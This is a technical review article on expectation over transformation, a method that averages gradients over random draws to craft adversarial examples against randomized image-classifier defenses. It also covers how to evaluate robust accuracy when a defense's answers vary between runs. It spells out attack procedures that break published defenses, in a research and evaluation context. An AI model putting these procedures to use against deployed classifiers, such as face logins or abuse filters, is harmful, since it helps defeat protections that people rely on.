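# Expectation over Transformation: Averaging Gradients to Attack Randomized Defenses

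## Attacking a classifier whose answers are random

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for fooling image classifiers and other machine learning models when randomness affects their input or computation. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input. If the model transforms its input at random before classifying it, that gradient changes between runs. An EOT attack therefore averages the gradient over many runs and follows the average. Researchers first used the method in 2017 to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles, and within a year they had used it against defenses that rely on randomness.

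### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that stays similar to the original but shifts the model's prediction to suit the attacker. A perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker can change the input. It usually caps the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the length of the whole change as a vector. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, which people barely notice. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand.

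A classifier with K classes first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$F_i(x) = \frac{\exp(Z_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(Z_j(x))},$$

and the classifier outputs the most probable label. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the manual of an open-source library of attacks and defenses, give the usual loss as the cross-entropy $L(x,y) = -\log F_y(x)$, where y is the true label. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true label falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

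Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as maximizing $L(x+\delta, y)$ over every perturbation δ in an allowed set S. Their tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update k times:

$$x^{j+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{j} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{j}, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry gives the direction in which a small change to the pixel raises the loss. Each pixel moves by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then brings the image back into the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The method is called projected gradient descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for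 the chosen label.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. If they were right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand gradient attacks in general. But their experiments used networks that compute the same function every time, so at each step PGD used the gradient of the same function that would later classify the image.

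### Why a gradient from one draw can fail on the next

A stochastic defense draws fresh random numbers at prediction time, so its output for a fixed input can vary. A draw is one realization of that randomness, such as a rotation angle or a noise vector. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a paper on making networks robust by running their processors at low voltage, sorts these defenses by whether the randomness enters at the input, the intermediate features or the parameters. Random input transformations resize, crop, pad or recompress the image before the network sees it. BaRT, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists among defenses applied at prediction time, uses many such transformations. Other defenses add noise to the network's activations or weights, or keep several networks and pick one at random for each query. Purification regenerates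 the image with a generative model before classification. Diffusion purification, now the most closely studied version, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model to try to remove the perturbation as well.

If an attacker ignores the randomness, a step that raises the loss on one draw can lower it on the next. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the loss is $3a - b$, where $a$ is the first pixel the classifier receives and $b$ the second. The defense swaps the pixels with probability one half. Without a swap, the gradient is (3, −1), so a signed step of size ε raises $x_1$, lowers $x_2$ and adds 4ε to the loss. If the next draw swaps the pixels, the loss becomes $3x_2 - x_1$, and the same step lowers it by 4ε. The average of the two gradients is (1, 1), so a signed step along it raises both pixels. This adds only 2ε to the loss, but it does so whether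 or not the pixels are swapped.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, measured the effect on real images. Their defense resizes a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330, then pads it with zeros to 331×331 in a random position, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. They took 5,000 images that the network Inception-v3 classified correctly and attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner method, an iterative search for a small perturbation, computing every gradient through a single fixed pattern. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% on that pattern, but accuracy on new random patterns was 97.4%, about the same as the defended network's 97.3% on clean images.

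Part of this contrast probably comes from the attack itself. The Carlini–Wagner method penalizes large perturbations, so its images tend to lie just across the decision boundary for the pattern under attack, and a little resizing can push them back. A cruder attack, a single signed gradient step of 10 brightness levels computed through the same fixed pattern, transferred better. It left accuracy at 34.7% on that pattern and 51.8% on fresh ones. So a gradient from one draw can still help against the next, but an attack that optimizes hard against a single draw may lose nearly all its effect when the draw changes.

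### Averaging over draws

EOT grew out of a debate about self-driving cars. In July 2017, other researchers suggested that such cars would be hard to fool because their cameras see each object from many distances and angles. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are brittle. An attack had made Inception-v3 label a tabby cat a desktop computer, but zooming by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. To overcome this, Athalye optimized the adversarial image for many views at once.

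Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wrote this as a new optimization problem. Let T be a distribution of transformations, t one draw from it and $\hat y$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the image $\hat x$ that solves

$$\max_{\hat x} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid t(\hat x))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat x - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

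For a continuous range of angles or zooms nobody can compute this expectation exactly. But the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient,

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\right],$$

provided the defense meets some conditions that not every defense meets. The attacker can therefore estimate the right-hand side by sampling. For an untargeted attack, the PGD step with m draws is

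$$x^{j+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{j} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(t_i(x^{j}), y)\right)\right), \qquad t_1, \dots, t_m \sim T.$$

The attacker samples m new transformations at every step, so an attack of k steps requires k × m gradient computations per image. The rest of PGD stays the same, so the method is easy to add to existing code. The library of Nicolae and colleagues implements it as a wrapper that replaces a model's predictions and gradients with averages over a chosen number of random transformations.

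Athalye and Sutskever tested whether the fresh sampling matters. They tried to make a classifier label a cat as an oil filter at every zoom from 1x to 5x. Plain PGD worked only at 1x. PGD against a fixed set of five zoom levels worked at those levels but failed in between, because the attack had overfitted the perturbation to them. Only EOT, which drew zooms at random from the whole range, worked reliably at every zoom.

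In the tutorial *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye first used 100 steps of plain PGD to make Inception-v3 classify an image of a cat as guacamole. The model no longer gave that label when the image was rotated by 22.5 degrees. Averaging the loss over 10 random rotations at each of 300 steps produced an image that kept the guacamole label across rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. This attack computed 3,000 gradients, compared with 100 for the first. It also allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness levels instead of 2, so the averaging does not account for the whole improvement.

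For physical objects, the transformations have to approximate the effects of printing, photography and the surroundings. In the later version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, T covered camera distance, rotation, background, lighting, noise and the color errors of 3D printing. Although this was a crude model of printing and photography, a classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59%. The paper also notes that the method must fail against a transformation that replaces every pixel with a uniformly random value, because no perturbation can survive it. Such a transformation would also destroy the classifier's accuracy on clean images, so a defender who wants to keep that accuracy has to use milder ones.

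### Obfuscated gradients

If one image can fool a classifier under a distribution of transformations, random transformations look unpromising as a defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested this on nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. NIST describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any mitigations. For stochastic defenses, the paper assumed that the attacker knew the network, the defense and the distribution of its randomness, but not the random values drawn at prediction.

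Seven of the nine defenses seemed strong because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design denies the attacker a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. They found three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the defense has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary with the defense's random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long chain of computations and the derivative becomes extremely small or large along the way. EOT addresses stochastic gradients. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defense exactly in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a similar, smoother function in the backward pass.

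Three of the seven defenses relied on randomness, and all three fell to 0% accuracy.

- **Stochastic activation pruning** sets some of a network's activations to zero at random. Its designers had tested it only against a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 10 draws per step and also repaired a numerical instability in the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images, dropped to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the network erred on 10 draws out of 10, accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10%.
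- **Random resizing and padding** is the defense of Xie and colleagues, whose own strongest attack, against 21 fixed patterns at once, had left Inception-v3 at 32.8%. EOT brought it to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even under the rule of 10 errors in 10 draws, and every attack produced the exact label the attacker wanted.
- **Random input reconstruction**, from Guo and colleagues, drops pixels and fills them in again, or rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones. Its designers reported accuracy above 60% for the strongest versions. These operations are random and also have no usable derivative, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget the designers had considered.

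Xie and colleagues had considered attacking the resizing defense by fooling all 12,528 patterns together, but they dismissed this stronger attack as "computationally impossible" and wrote that it might not even converge. EOT doesn't need to try every pattern. It samples a few at each step and relies on the patterns having enough in common that progress on one sample helps with the rest. An attack that used only the 21 fixed patterns could overfit to them, much as it could with the five fixed zoom levels in the cat experiment. Athalye and colleagues also objected to the argument about computation time, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

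"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists symptoms that should make a defender suspicious. With enough distortion any attack should succeed every time, so a success rate that stays below 100% with unlimited distortion points to a broken attack. Other signs are that random search finds adversarial examples where gradients do not, that attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it, that allowing more distortion does not help, or that one large step beats many small ones. The results of Xie and colleagues already showed the last sign. A single-step attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack on the same 21 patterns left it at 62.9%. The comparison is loose because the two attacks had different distortion limits, but it should have prompted a closer look.

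The two defenses that kept their claimed robustness both used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples and needs no randomness at prediction. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 budget. It is less clear how much averaging itself contributed to the 2018 result, because Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later found in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that standard attacks with more and smaller steps do well without EOT when a defense is not random enough.

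### An early test outside classification

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar effect in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene. They scored a network by how well its labeled regions overlap the true ones, and reported the score on attacked images as a percentage of the score on clean images. A perturbation computed for the network Deeplab v2 at full resolution cut this percentage to 15.5% at that resolution, but only to 96.9% at half resolution. A perturbation computed for three resolutions together cut it to between 16.8% and 20.4% at all three.

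Arnab and colleagues then put random transformations in front of the network: JPEG compression of varying quality, blur, color jitter and conversion to grayscale. All four raised robustness substantially against an attacker who ignored them. They next gave the attacker the distribution of transformations, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The new attack averaged the gradient over 10 draws per step and treated JPEG compression, which has no usable derivative, as if it left the image unchanged. Random compression and blur helped only marginally against this attack, and jitter and grayscale did not help at all.

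The attacker did need the right distribution of transformations. Perturbations aimed at random compression or blur transferred poorly to a network that used grayscale or color jitter, although perturbations aimed at grayscale transferred better than the rest. Arnab and colleagues left open whether one perturbation could work against every transformation without the attacker modeling each one.

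## What counts as a successful attack when answers vary

A deterministic classifier gives an attacked image one label, so its robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it still labels correctly. With a stochastic defense the label can change between draws, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding from several labels whether an attack succeeded. Athalye and colleagues counted some of their attacks as successful only if all ten of ten draws gave errors, which is about as strict as a rule can be for an attacker. Other rules are much easier to satisfy, and the choice can change the result substantially. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that one attack algorithm against a diffusion purification defense left robust accuracy at 17.58% under one rule and 47.72% under another.

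### Four scores

Take S attacked images and n independent draws for each. Let $\hat y_{ij}$ be the predicted label for image j on draw i, and let $c_{ij}$ equal 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise.

- The single-draw score uses one draw per image: $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j c_{1j}$. It describes a service that runs the defense once per query, facing an attacker who gets one try.
- The average score is the share of correct answers over all images and draws: $\frac{1}{nS}\sum_j\sum_i c_{ij}$. It describes the same deployment as the single-draw score but estimates its accuracy with less noise.
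- The majority-vote score counts an image as robust if the most common of its n labels is correct: $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{mode}(\hat y_{1j},\dots,\hat y_{nj}) = y_j]$. It describes a service that runs the defense n times per query and returns the winning label.
- The worst-of-n score counts an image as robust only if every draw is correct: $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j \min_i c_{ij}$. It describes a service that runs the defense once per query but lets the attacker submit the same image n times, when one error is enough.

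If $p_j$ is the chance that a fresh draw labels image j correctly, the first two scores both have expected value $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j p_j$, and the worst-of-n score has expected value $\frac{1}{S}\sum_j p_j^n$. On the same draws, the worst-of-n score is never higher than the average or the vote, because an image labeled correctly on every draw counts fully toward both. The vote can be higher or lower than the average.

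The average score hides how errors are spread across images. Suppose one defense errs on 10% of draws for every image, while another always fails on 10% of images and never on the rest. Both average 90%, but the first has an expected worst-of-ten score of 35% and the second still scores 90%. Kassis and colleagues make a weaker objection, that a few fragile images can dominate the average. That seems wrong, since each image can change the score by at most 1/S.

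All four rules, as written, count any wrong label as a failure. This suits a spam filter, which has only two labels. To get past a face login, an attacker usually has to be mistaken for one particular person, so a worst-of-n score that counts any error exaggerates the danger.

### Ten tries and a vote of eleven

Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of being misclassified on each draw. An attacker who can try ten times has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of causing at least one error. If a service instead takes a vote of eleven draws, the result can be wrong only if at least six of them err, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening.

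However, voting helps only while the correct label is more likely than any other. The table shows the worst case for a vote, in which all wrong answers agree on one label.

| Chance of error per draw | One draw correct | Ten draws all correct | Vote of eleven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 99.97% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

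An attacker can also retry against a service that answers by majority vote. If each draw has a 10% chance of being wrong and the service votes over eleven draws, a thousand queries would produce at least one wrong answer about a quarter of the time. With a 40% error rate per draw, ten queries would produce at least one wrong answer 94% of the time.

### Clean accuracy under the same rule

Randomized defenses also misclassify some images that nobody has attacked, and a strict rule raises that error rate too. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested DiffPure, a standard diffusion purification defense, on 512 clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy averaged 90.98% over ten draws, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly on all ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the figures were 53.18% and 26.52%. On an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet they were 97.03%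 and 95.31%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

Comparing worst-of-ten accuracy under attack with average clean accuracy attributes to the attack some errors that the defense makes without it. When Wang and colleagues ran PGD against DiffPure with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the worst-of-ten accuracy was 44.53%. That is 46 points below the average clean accuracy, but 32 points below the worst-of-ten clean accuracy. The attack lowered average accuracy by only 13 points.

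Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy on a single draw beside their worst-of-n scores, arguing that an honest user submits an image once while an attacker may retry. That is a fair description of both parties, and single-draw clean accuracy is the right measure of how useful the service is. But comparing it with a worst-of-n score doesn't show how much damage the perturbation did, because an attacker who resubmitted the unmodified image ten times would sometimes succeed too.

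A related problem arises when evaluators attack only the images that the defense already classifies correctly. *QShield* (2026), a paper on networks that combine quantum and classical circuits, runs each image 20 times without an attack and then attacks those classified correctly in most runs. An image that passes 11 of the 20 clean runs qualifies, although the defense misclassifies it in 45% of them. Averaging over 20 runs does keep the noise per image modest, with a standard error in measured accuracy of at most $0.5/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.11.

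### Whether retries make randomness a liability

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness in a defense helps an attacker who can retry. They compare a random classifier with a deterministic copy, made by choosing the random numbers once and reusing them for every query. If the random classifier is correct on an image with probability p each time it draws fresh random numbers, the copy is also correct with probability p, taken over the initial choice. The copy repeats its first answer, so after r tries with the same image, the probability that it has made no errors is still p. For the random classifier, that probability is $p^r$, which is smaller when r > 1 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until a parent gives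 in.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defense that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the answers into votes of various sizes and computed how often an attacker who resubmitted the same image, without optimizing a perturbation, would see at least one error. With repeated tries, the random version did worse than the deterministic version at every vote size, including the 100 copies per vote that the defense's designers had used.

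The argument holds for an attacker who resubmits an unchanged image. But a persistent attacker facing a deterministic classifier would change the image between tries, so the deterministic copy might not withstand a long series of queries. Randomness gives the attacker the additional option of resubmitting the same image, which requires no gradients or knowledge of the model.

Lucas and colleagues also claim that removing the randomness only slightly reduces robustness against a white-box attacker, but their evidence is uneven. For randomized smoothing, PGD did about equally well against both versions once a vote included around five noisy copies. A defense that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, a network trained to score how natural an image looks, behaved almost identically with and without fresh noise. But DiffPure kept 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and only 67% with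 a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. The 21-point drop with one pattern is a real loss, though Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survived. Either the defense is easier to fool with fixed noise, or fresh noise was hampering the attack. Later attacks brought the random version well below 67%, so the original attack's weakness explains at least part of the gap.

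Fixing the noise can also invalidate randomized smoothing's mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the vote. The guarantee depends on fresh noise, so it no longer applies if the attacker knows the fixed noise.

An evaluator can test a deterministic defense by brute force. Lucas and colleagues picked between one and six directions in the space of images, laid a grid over them within the attacker's budget and checked every point. They tried this on k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in a layer. Grid search found 95% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable. One run of PGD found 63%, compared with 92% on an undefended network. PGD's lower rate against the defense is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and evaluating a deterministic copy of the defense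 when it can't be avoided.

A service can limit repeated attempts by blocking an account after a few failures. If a login allows five attempts and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting the attacker, the attacker gets in 41% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts they would eventually succeed. Wang and colleagues give the example of laboratory doors that allow five attempts at face recognition. Kassis and colleagues argue that many services keep no record of earlier attempts, such as filters for spam, phishing and child abuse material, so an attacker can keep resubmitting. Blocking therefore limits the attacker's chance of success where the service can link attempts to one person, but that chance is low only if the error rate per attempt is also low.

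A defender who allows r tries has to estimate the chance that an image survives all of them. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate requires at least r scoring draws. If f of the n draws are errors, the best unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{R}_r = \binom{n-r}{f} \Big/ \binom{n}{f},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of r draws that contain no error. With 2 errors in 20 draws and 10 tries allowed, it gives 24%. Putting the observed 10% error rate into $(1-e)^{10}$ gives 35%, and this shortcut overestimates robustness on average. With only one scoring draw the problem is much worse, because the observed error rate is always 0 or 1.

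### Counting a lucky draw as a success

Many attacks check after each step whether the classifier has failed, and stop if it has. This creates a selection error when the classifier is random. Suppose the classifier has a 1% chance of mislabeling an image on each draw, and the perturbation doesn't change that chance. An attack that checks once at each of 100 steps will record a "success" 63% of the time, but the classifier would still label the saved image correctly on 99% of new draws.

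Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, found such borderline images when testing their own defense, which purifies an image with 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy-based model. Predictions based on about 10 draws changed from run to run for many images, but with about 150 draws the same images were consistently classified correctly. They proposed to treat the defense as the deterministic classifier

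$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\left[f(T(x))\right],$$

where T is the random purification and f the network's logits. Averaging the logits over enough draws approximates F. Their attack classified the image with 15 draws at each step. Whenever that gave a wrong label, they checked again with 150 draws and counted a success only if the label was still wrong. This costs far less than using 150 draws at every step. It reduces the selection error without removing it, since each recheck is another chance to fail, and Hill and colleagues suspected that some of the late successes in very long attacks came from leftover randomness.

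Averaging logits can give a different result from voting. If the correct label leads by 1 on two draws and trails by 5 on the third, it wins the vote but loses the average. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already described averaging log-probabilities over five draws to make a random defense easier to attack. Hill and colleagues went further and argued that a fair evaluation has to score the averaged classifier. That is true only if the deployed service also averages. If it runs one purification per query, a score based on 150 draws measures a system that uses more computation than the one an attacker will face.

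The worst-of-n rule can also introduce a selection error. Kassis and colleagues describe the rule as checking n purifications at every attack step, and the algorithm of Wang and colleagues keeps the lowest robustness recorded at any step. With 10 draws at each of 100 steps, an image gets up to 1,000 chances to be misclassified. An image with a 1% error rate has a 90% chance of being classified correctly on all 10 draws, but almost no chance on all 1,000. The result is a valid measure of risk if the attacker can submit every intermediate image ten times, but it doesn't measure the risk from only ten tries. This difference may explain part of the 32-point drop for DiffPure. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing one final image per input and scoring it with fresh draws.

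### Scoring saved images again

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) separate the two stages this way. They save the attacked images, then send them through the defense as many times as they like and average the logits. For the energy-based defense, rescoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

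One experiment consisted of three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, defended by diffusion purification. With one scoring draw, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of 5.36 points. The standard deviation fell to 2.55 points with 30 draws and 1.67 with 50. Each image accounts for 1.67 points, so the three 50-draw results, in order, were one image apart. Three trials are too few to measure the spread accurately, but it shrank with more draws, as theory predicts.

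Du and colleagues also rescored images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purification whose designers had reported a robust accuracy of 46.88%. On 510 images, the saved examples gave a robust accuracy of 55.49% with one scoring draw and 61.57% with 50. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to the scoring protocol, and warn that reporting the first image to fail can exaggerate an attack's strength. The rise from 55.49% to 61.57% is better evidence of this than the gap from the original figure, which comes from a different run, because only the number of scoring draws changed.

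Averaging over more scoring draws can raise or lower a defense's robust accuracy. When the number of draws increased from 1 to 50, robust accuracy fell from 45.69% to 42.75% under Du and colleagues' own ℓ∞ attack, but rose from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 attack. This happens because averaging favors the answer that is already most likely for each image. If an attack leaves every image with a 40% chance of error, a single draw scores 60% and a large enough vote scores 100%. If the attack raises that chance to 60% and the errors agree on one label, a single draw scores 40% and a large enough vote scores zero. Extra draws therefore help the defense when an attack leaves most images slightly on the correct side of the decision boundary, and hurt it when the attack pushes them slightly across. The worst-of-n score can only fall as draws are added to the same image, while the expected average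 score does not change.

### How much the choice of images matters

Attacks on purification are slow, so evaluators use few images. Wang and colleagues used 512 for CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues 510, and Kassis and colleagues 256. If the true robust accuracy is R, the standard error of a single-draw score on S randomly chosen images is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/S}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

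| Test images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Margin at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points | ±10.1 points |
| 256 | ±6.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | ±3.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.8 points |

Extra draws narrow these margins only a little. For the average score, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{S}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_j) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}{n}\right).$$

The first term comes from the choice of test images and the second from the defense's randomness, so only the second shrinks as n grows. Suppose a third of the images always pass, a third always fail, and a third pass half the time. With 512 images, going from 1 draw per image to 50 narrows the margin of error from ±4.3 points to ±3.6. Du and colleagues used the same 60 images in every trial, so their standard deviation of 1.67 points leaves out the first term. A score near 57% on 60 images is still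 uncertain by about 12.5 points either way as an estimate for all of CIFAR-10.

The margin-of-error formula fails when the measured robust accuracy is near zero. If none of 256 images survives an attack, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a true robust accuracy of 1.2% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than comparing them on separate samples, because only the images on which the attacks disagree matter. Kassis and colleagues dismissed a gap of 1.17 percentage points between two attacks as insignificant because it amounted to 3 images out of 256. Even if the attacks disagreed on only those 3 images, all three would favor the same attack a quarter of the time by chance if the attacks were equally strong. With separate samples of 256 images and robust accuracy near 50%, a difference must exceed about 8.7 points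 to be significant at the 5% level.

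## Which average the attack should maximize

The scoring rule also matters to the attacker, because the best perturbation under one rule can be a poor one under another. An EOT attack can average the losses, the softmax probabilities or the logits over the defense's random draws, and these choices can lead to different images.

### Three objectives

Let t be a draw from the distribution T, Z the logits, F the softmax probabilities and y the true label. With cross-entropy, an untargeted attacker can maximize

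- the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[-\log F_y(t(x))\right]$;
- the loss of the expected softmax, $-\log \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[F_y(t(x))\right]$;
- the loss of the expected logits, $-\log \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathbb{E}_{t}[Z(t(x))]\right)_y$.

Classic EOT uses the expected loss, as do some recent evaluations, such as *DRIFT* (2025). But other papers also use the name "EOT" for the other two averages. Hill and colleagues and Du and colleagues use it for the expected logits, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, use it for the loss of the expected prediction. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) even uses it for a gradient-free attack that averages a defense's outputs over repeated queries. So if an evaluation reports only "EOT", readers can't tell what the attack maximized.

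Jensen's inequality explains how the objectives differ. For a convex function, the function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The negative logarithm is convex, so

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[F_y(t(x))\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[-\log F_y(t(x))\right].$$

Cross-entropy is also convex in the logits, so the loss of the expected logits can't exceed the expected loss either. All three losses are equal if every draw gives the same logits, and they can differ when the logits vary between draws.

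An untargeted attacker who maximizes the expected loss is therefore raising an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, and that loss can fall while the bound rises. The inequality helps a targeted attacker, who minimizes the loss for a chosen label, because lowering the bound limits how high the loss of the averaged prediction can be. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes a targeted attack on a group of classifiers, replaced the loss of the averaged probabilities with the average loss for this reason and because the average loss is easier to optimize. The first EOT attacks, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, were also targeted, so the expected loss suited them better than it suits untargeted tests of defenses.

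### An example with two draws

Suppose there are two classes and the defense has two equally likely draws. The attacker is choosing between images A and B.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class on each draw | 0.999 and 0.02 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Expected loss | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| Loss of the expected softmax | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Loss of the expected logits | 0.20 | 0.80 |
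| Mean probability of the correct class | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Draws that give the wrong label | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The expected loss is much higher at A, although the averaged prediction is wrong only at B. The loss on a single draw has no upper limit, so a very high loss on one draw can outweigh a low loss on another where the attack has had little effect.

The gradients show the same problem. Let $z_i$ be the correct logit minus the wrong one on draw $i$, and $p_i$ the probability of the correct class. Each objective's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of $-z_i$. Apart from a common factor, the weights are $1-p_i$ for the expected loss, $p_i(1-p_i)$ for the expected softmax and 1 for the expected logits. At image A, the draw that is already wrong gets 980 times the weight of the other draw under the expected loss, about 20 times under the expected softmax, and the same weight under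 the expected logits.

Averaging logits has its own flaw, which is that it can favor an image that fools the classifier on fewer draws. Suppose that, for one image, the correct class's logit leads by 2 on two draws and trails by 10 on a third. Its average lead is −2, so an attacker using expected logits would prefer this image to one where the correct class trails by 0.5 on every draw, even though the first image is misclassified on one draw in three and the second on all of them. The expected softmax ranks these two images correctly because the correct class's probability can't fall below zero, so making a wrong draw more wrong gains little.

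### What the experiments found

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, argued for the softmax version when attacking randomized smoothing. The defense's majority vote has no useful gradient, so they attacked the mean softmax over the noisy copies instead. They argued that maximizing the expected loss finds an image that fools the underlying network despite the noise, which is a different problem from fooling the smoothed classifier. The designers of randomized smoothing had suggested the expected loss but found attacks based on it ineffective.

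*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) had already compared averaging logits, predictions and losses across several ordinary classifiers, and found that averaging logits worked best.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, made the most direct comparison for a stochastic defense. The defense applies random sequences of image transformations to 20 copies of an image and averages the softmax outputs. Besides cross-entropy, they tried a margin loss, which they call "linear": the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. They tested four pairings of loss and average on 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. Accuracy without an attack was 89%. With 10 draws per step, three of the pairings gave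 these robust accuracies:

| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy (classic EOT) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean softmax | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Margin loss of the mean logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

Classic EOT was the weakest of the four overall. The margin loss and cross-entropy, both on the mean logits, were consistently the strongest. At 200 steps, increasing the draws from 5 to 20 barely changed classic EOT's result (74.8% and 76.1%), while the margin attack improved from 70.7% to 62.5%.

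However, the classic attack also shuffled the order of the transformations separately for every draw, while the other attacks used one order for all the draws in a step. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave classic EOT a shared order, robust accuracy fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. That drop is larger than any difference between objectives in the table, so the gap between classic EOT and the other attacks is poor evidence about the objective. The advantage of mean logits over mean softmax is more convincing because both attacks used a shared order.

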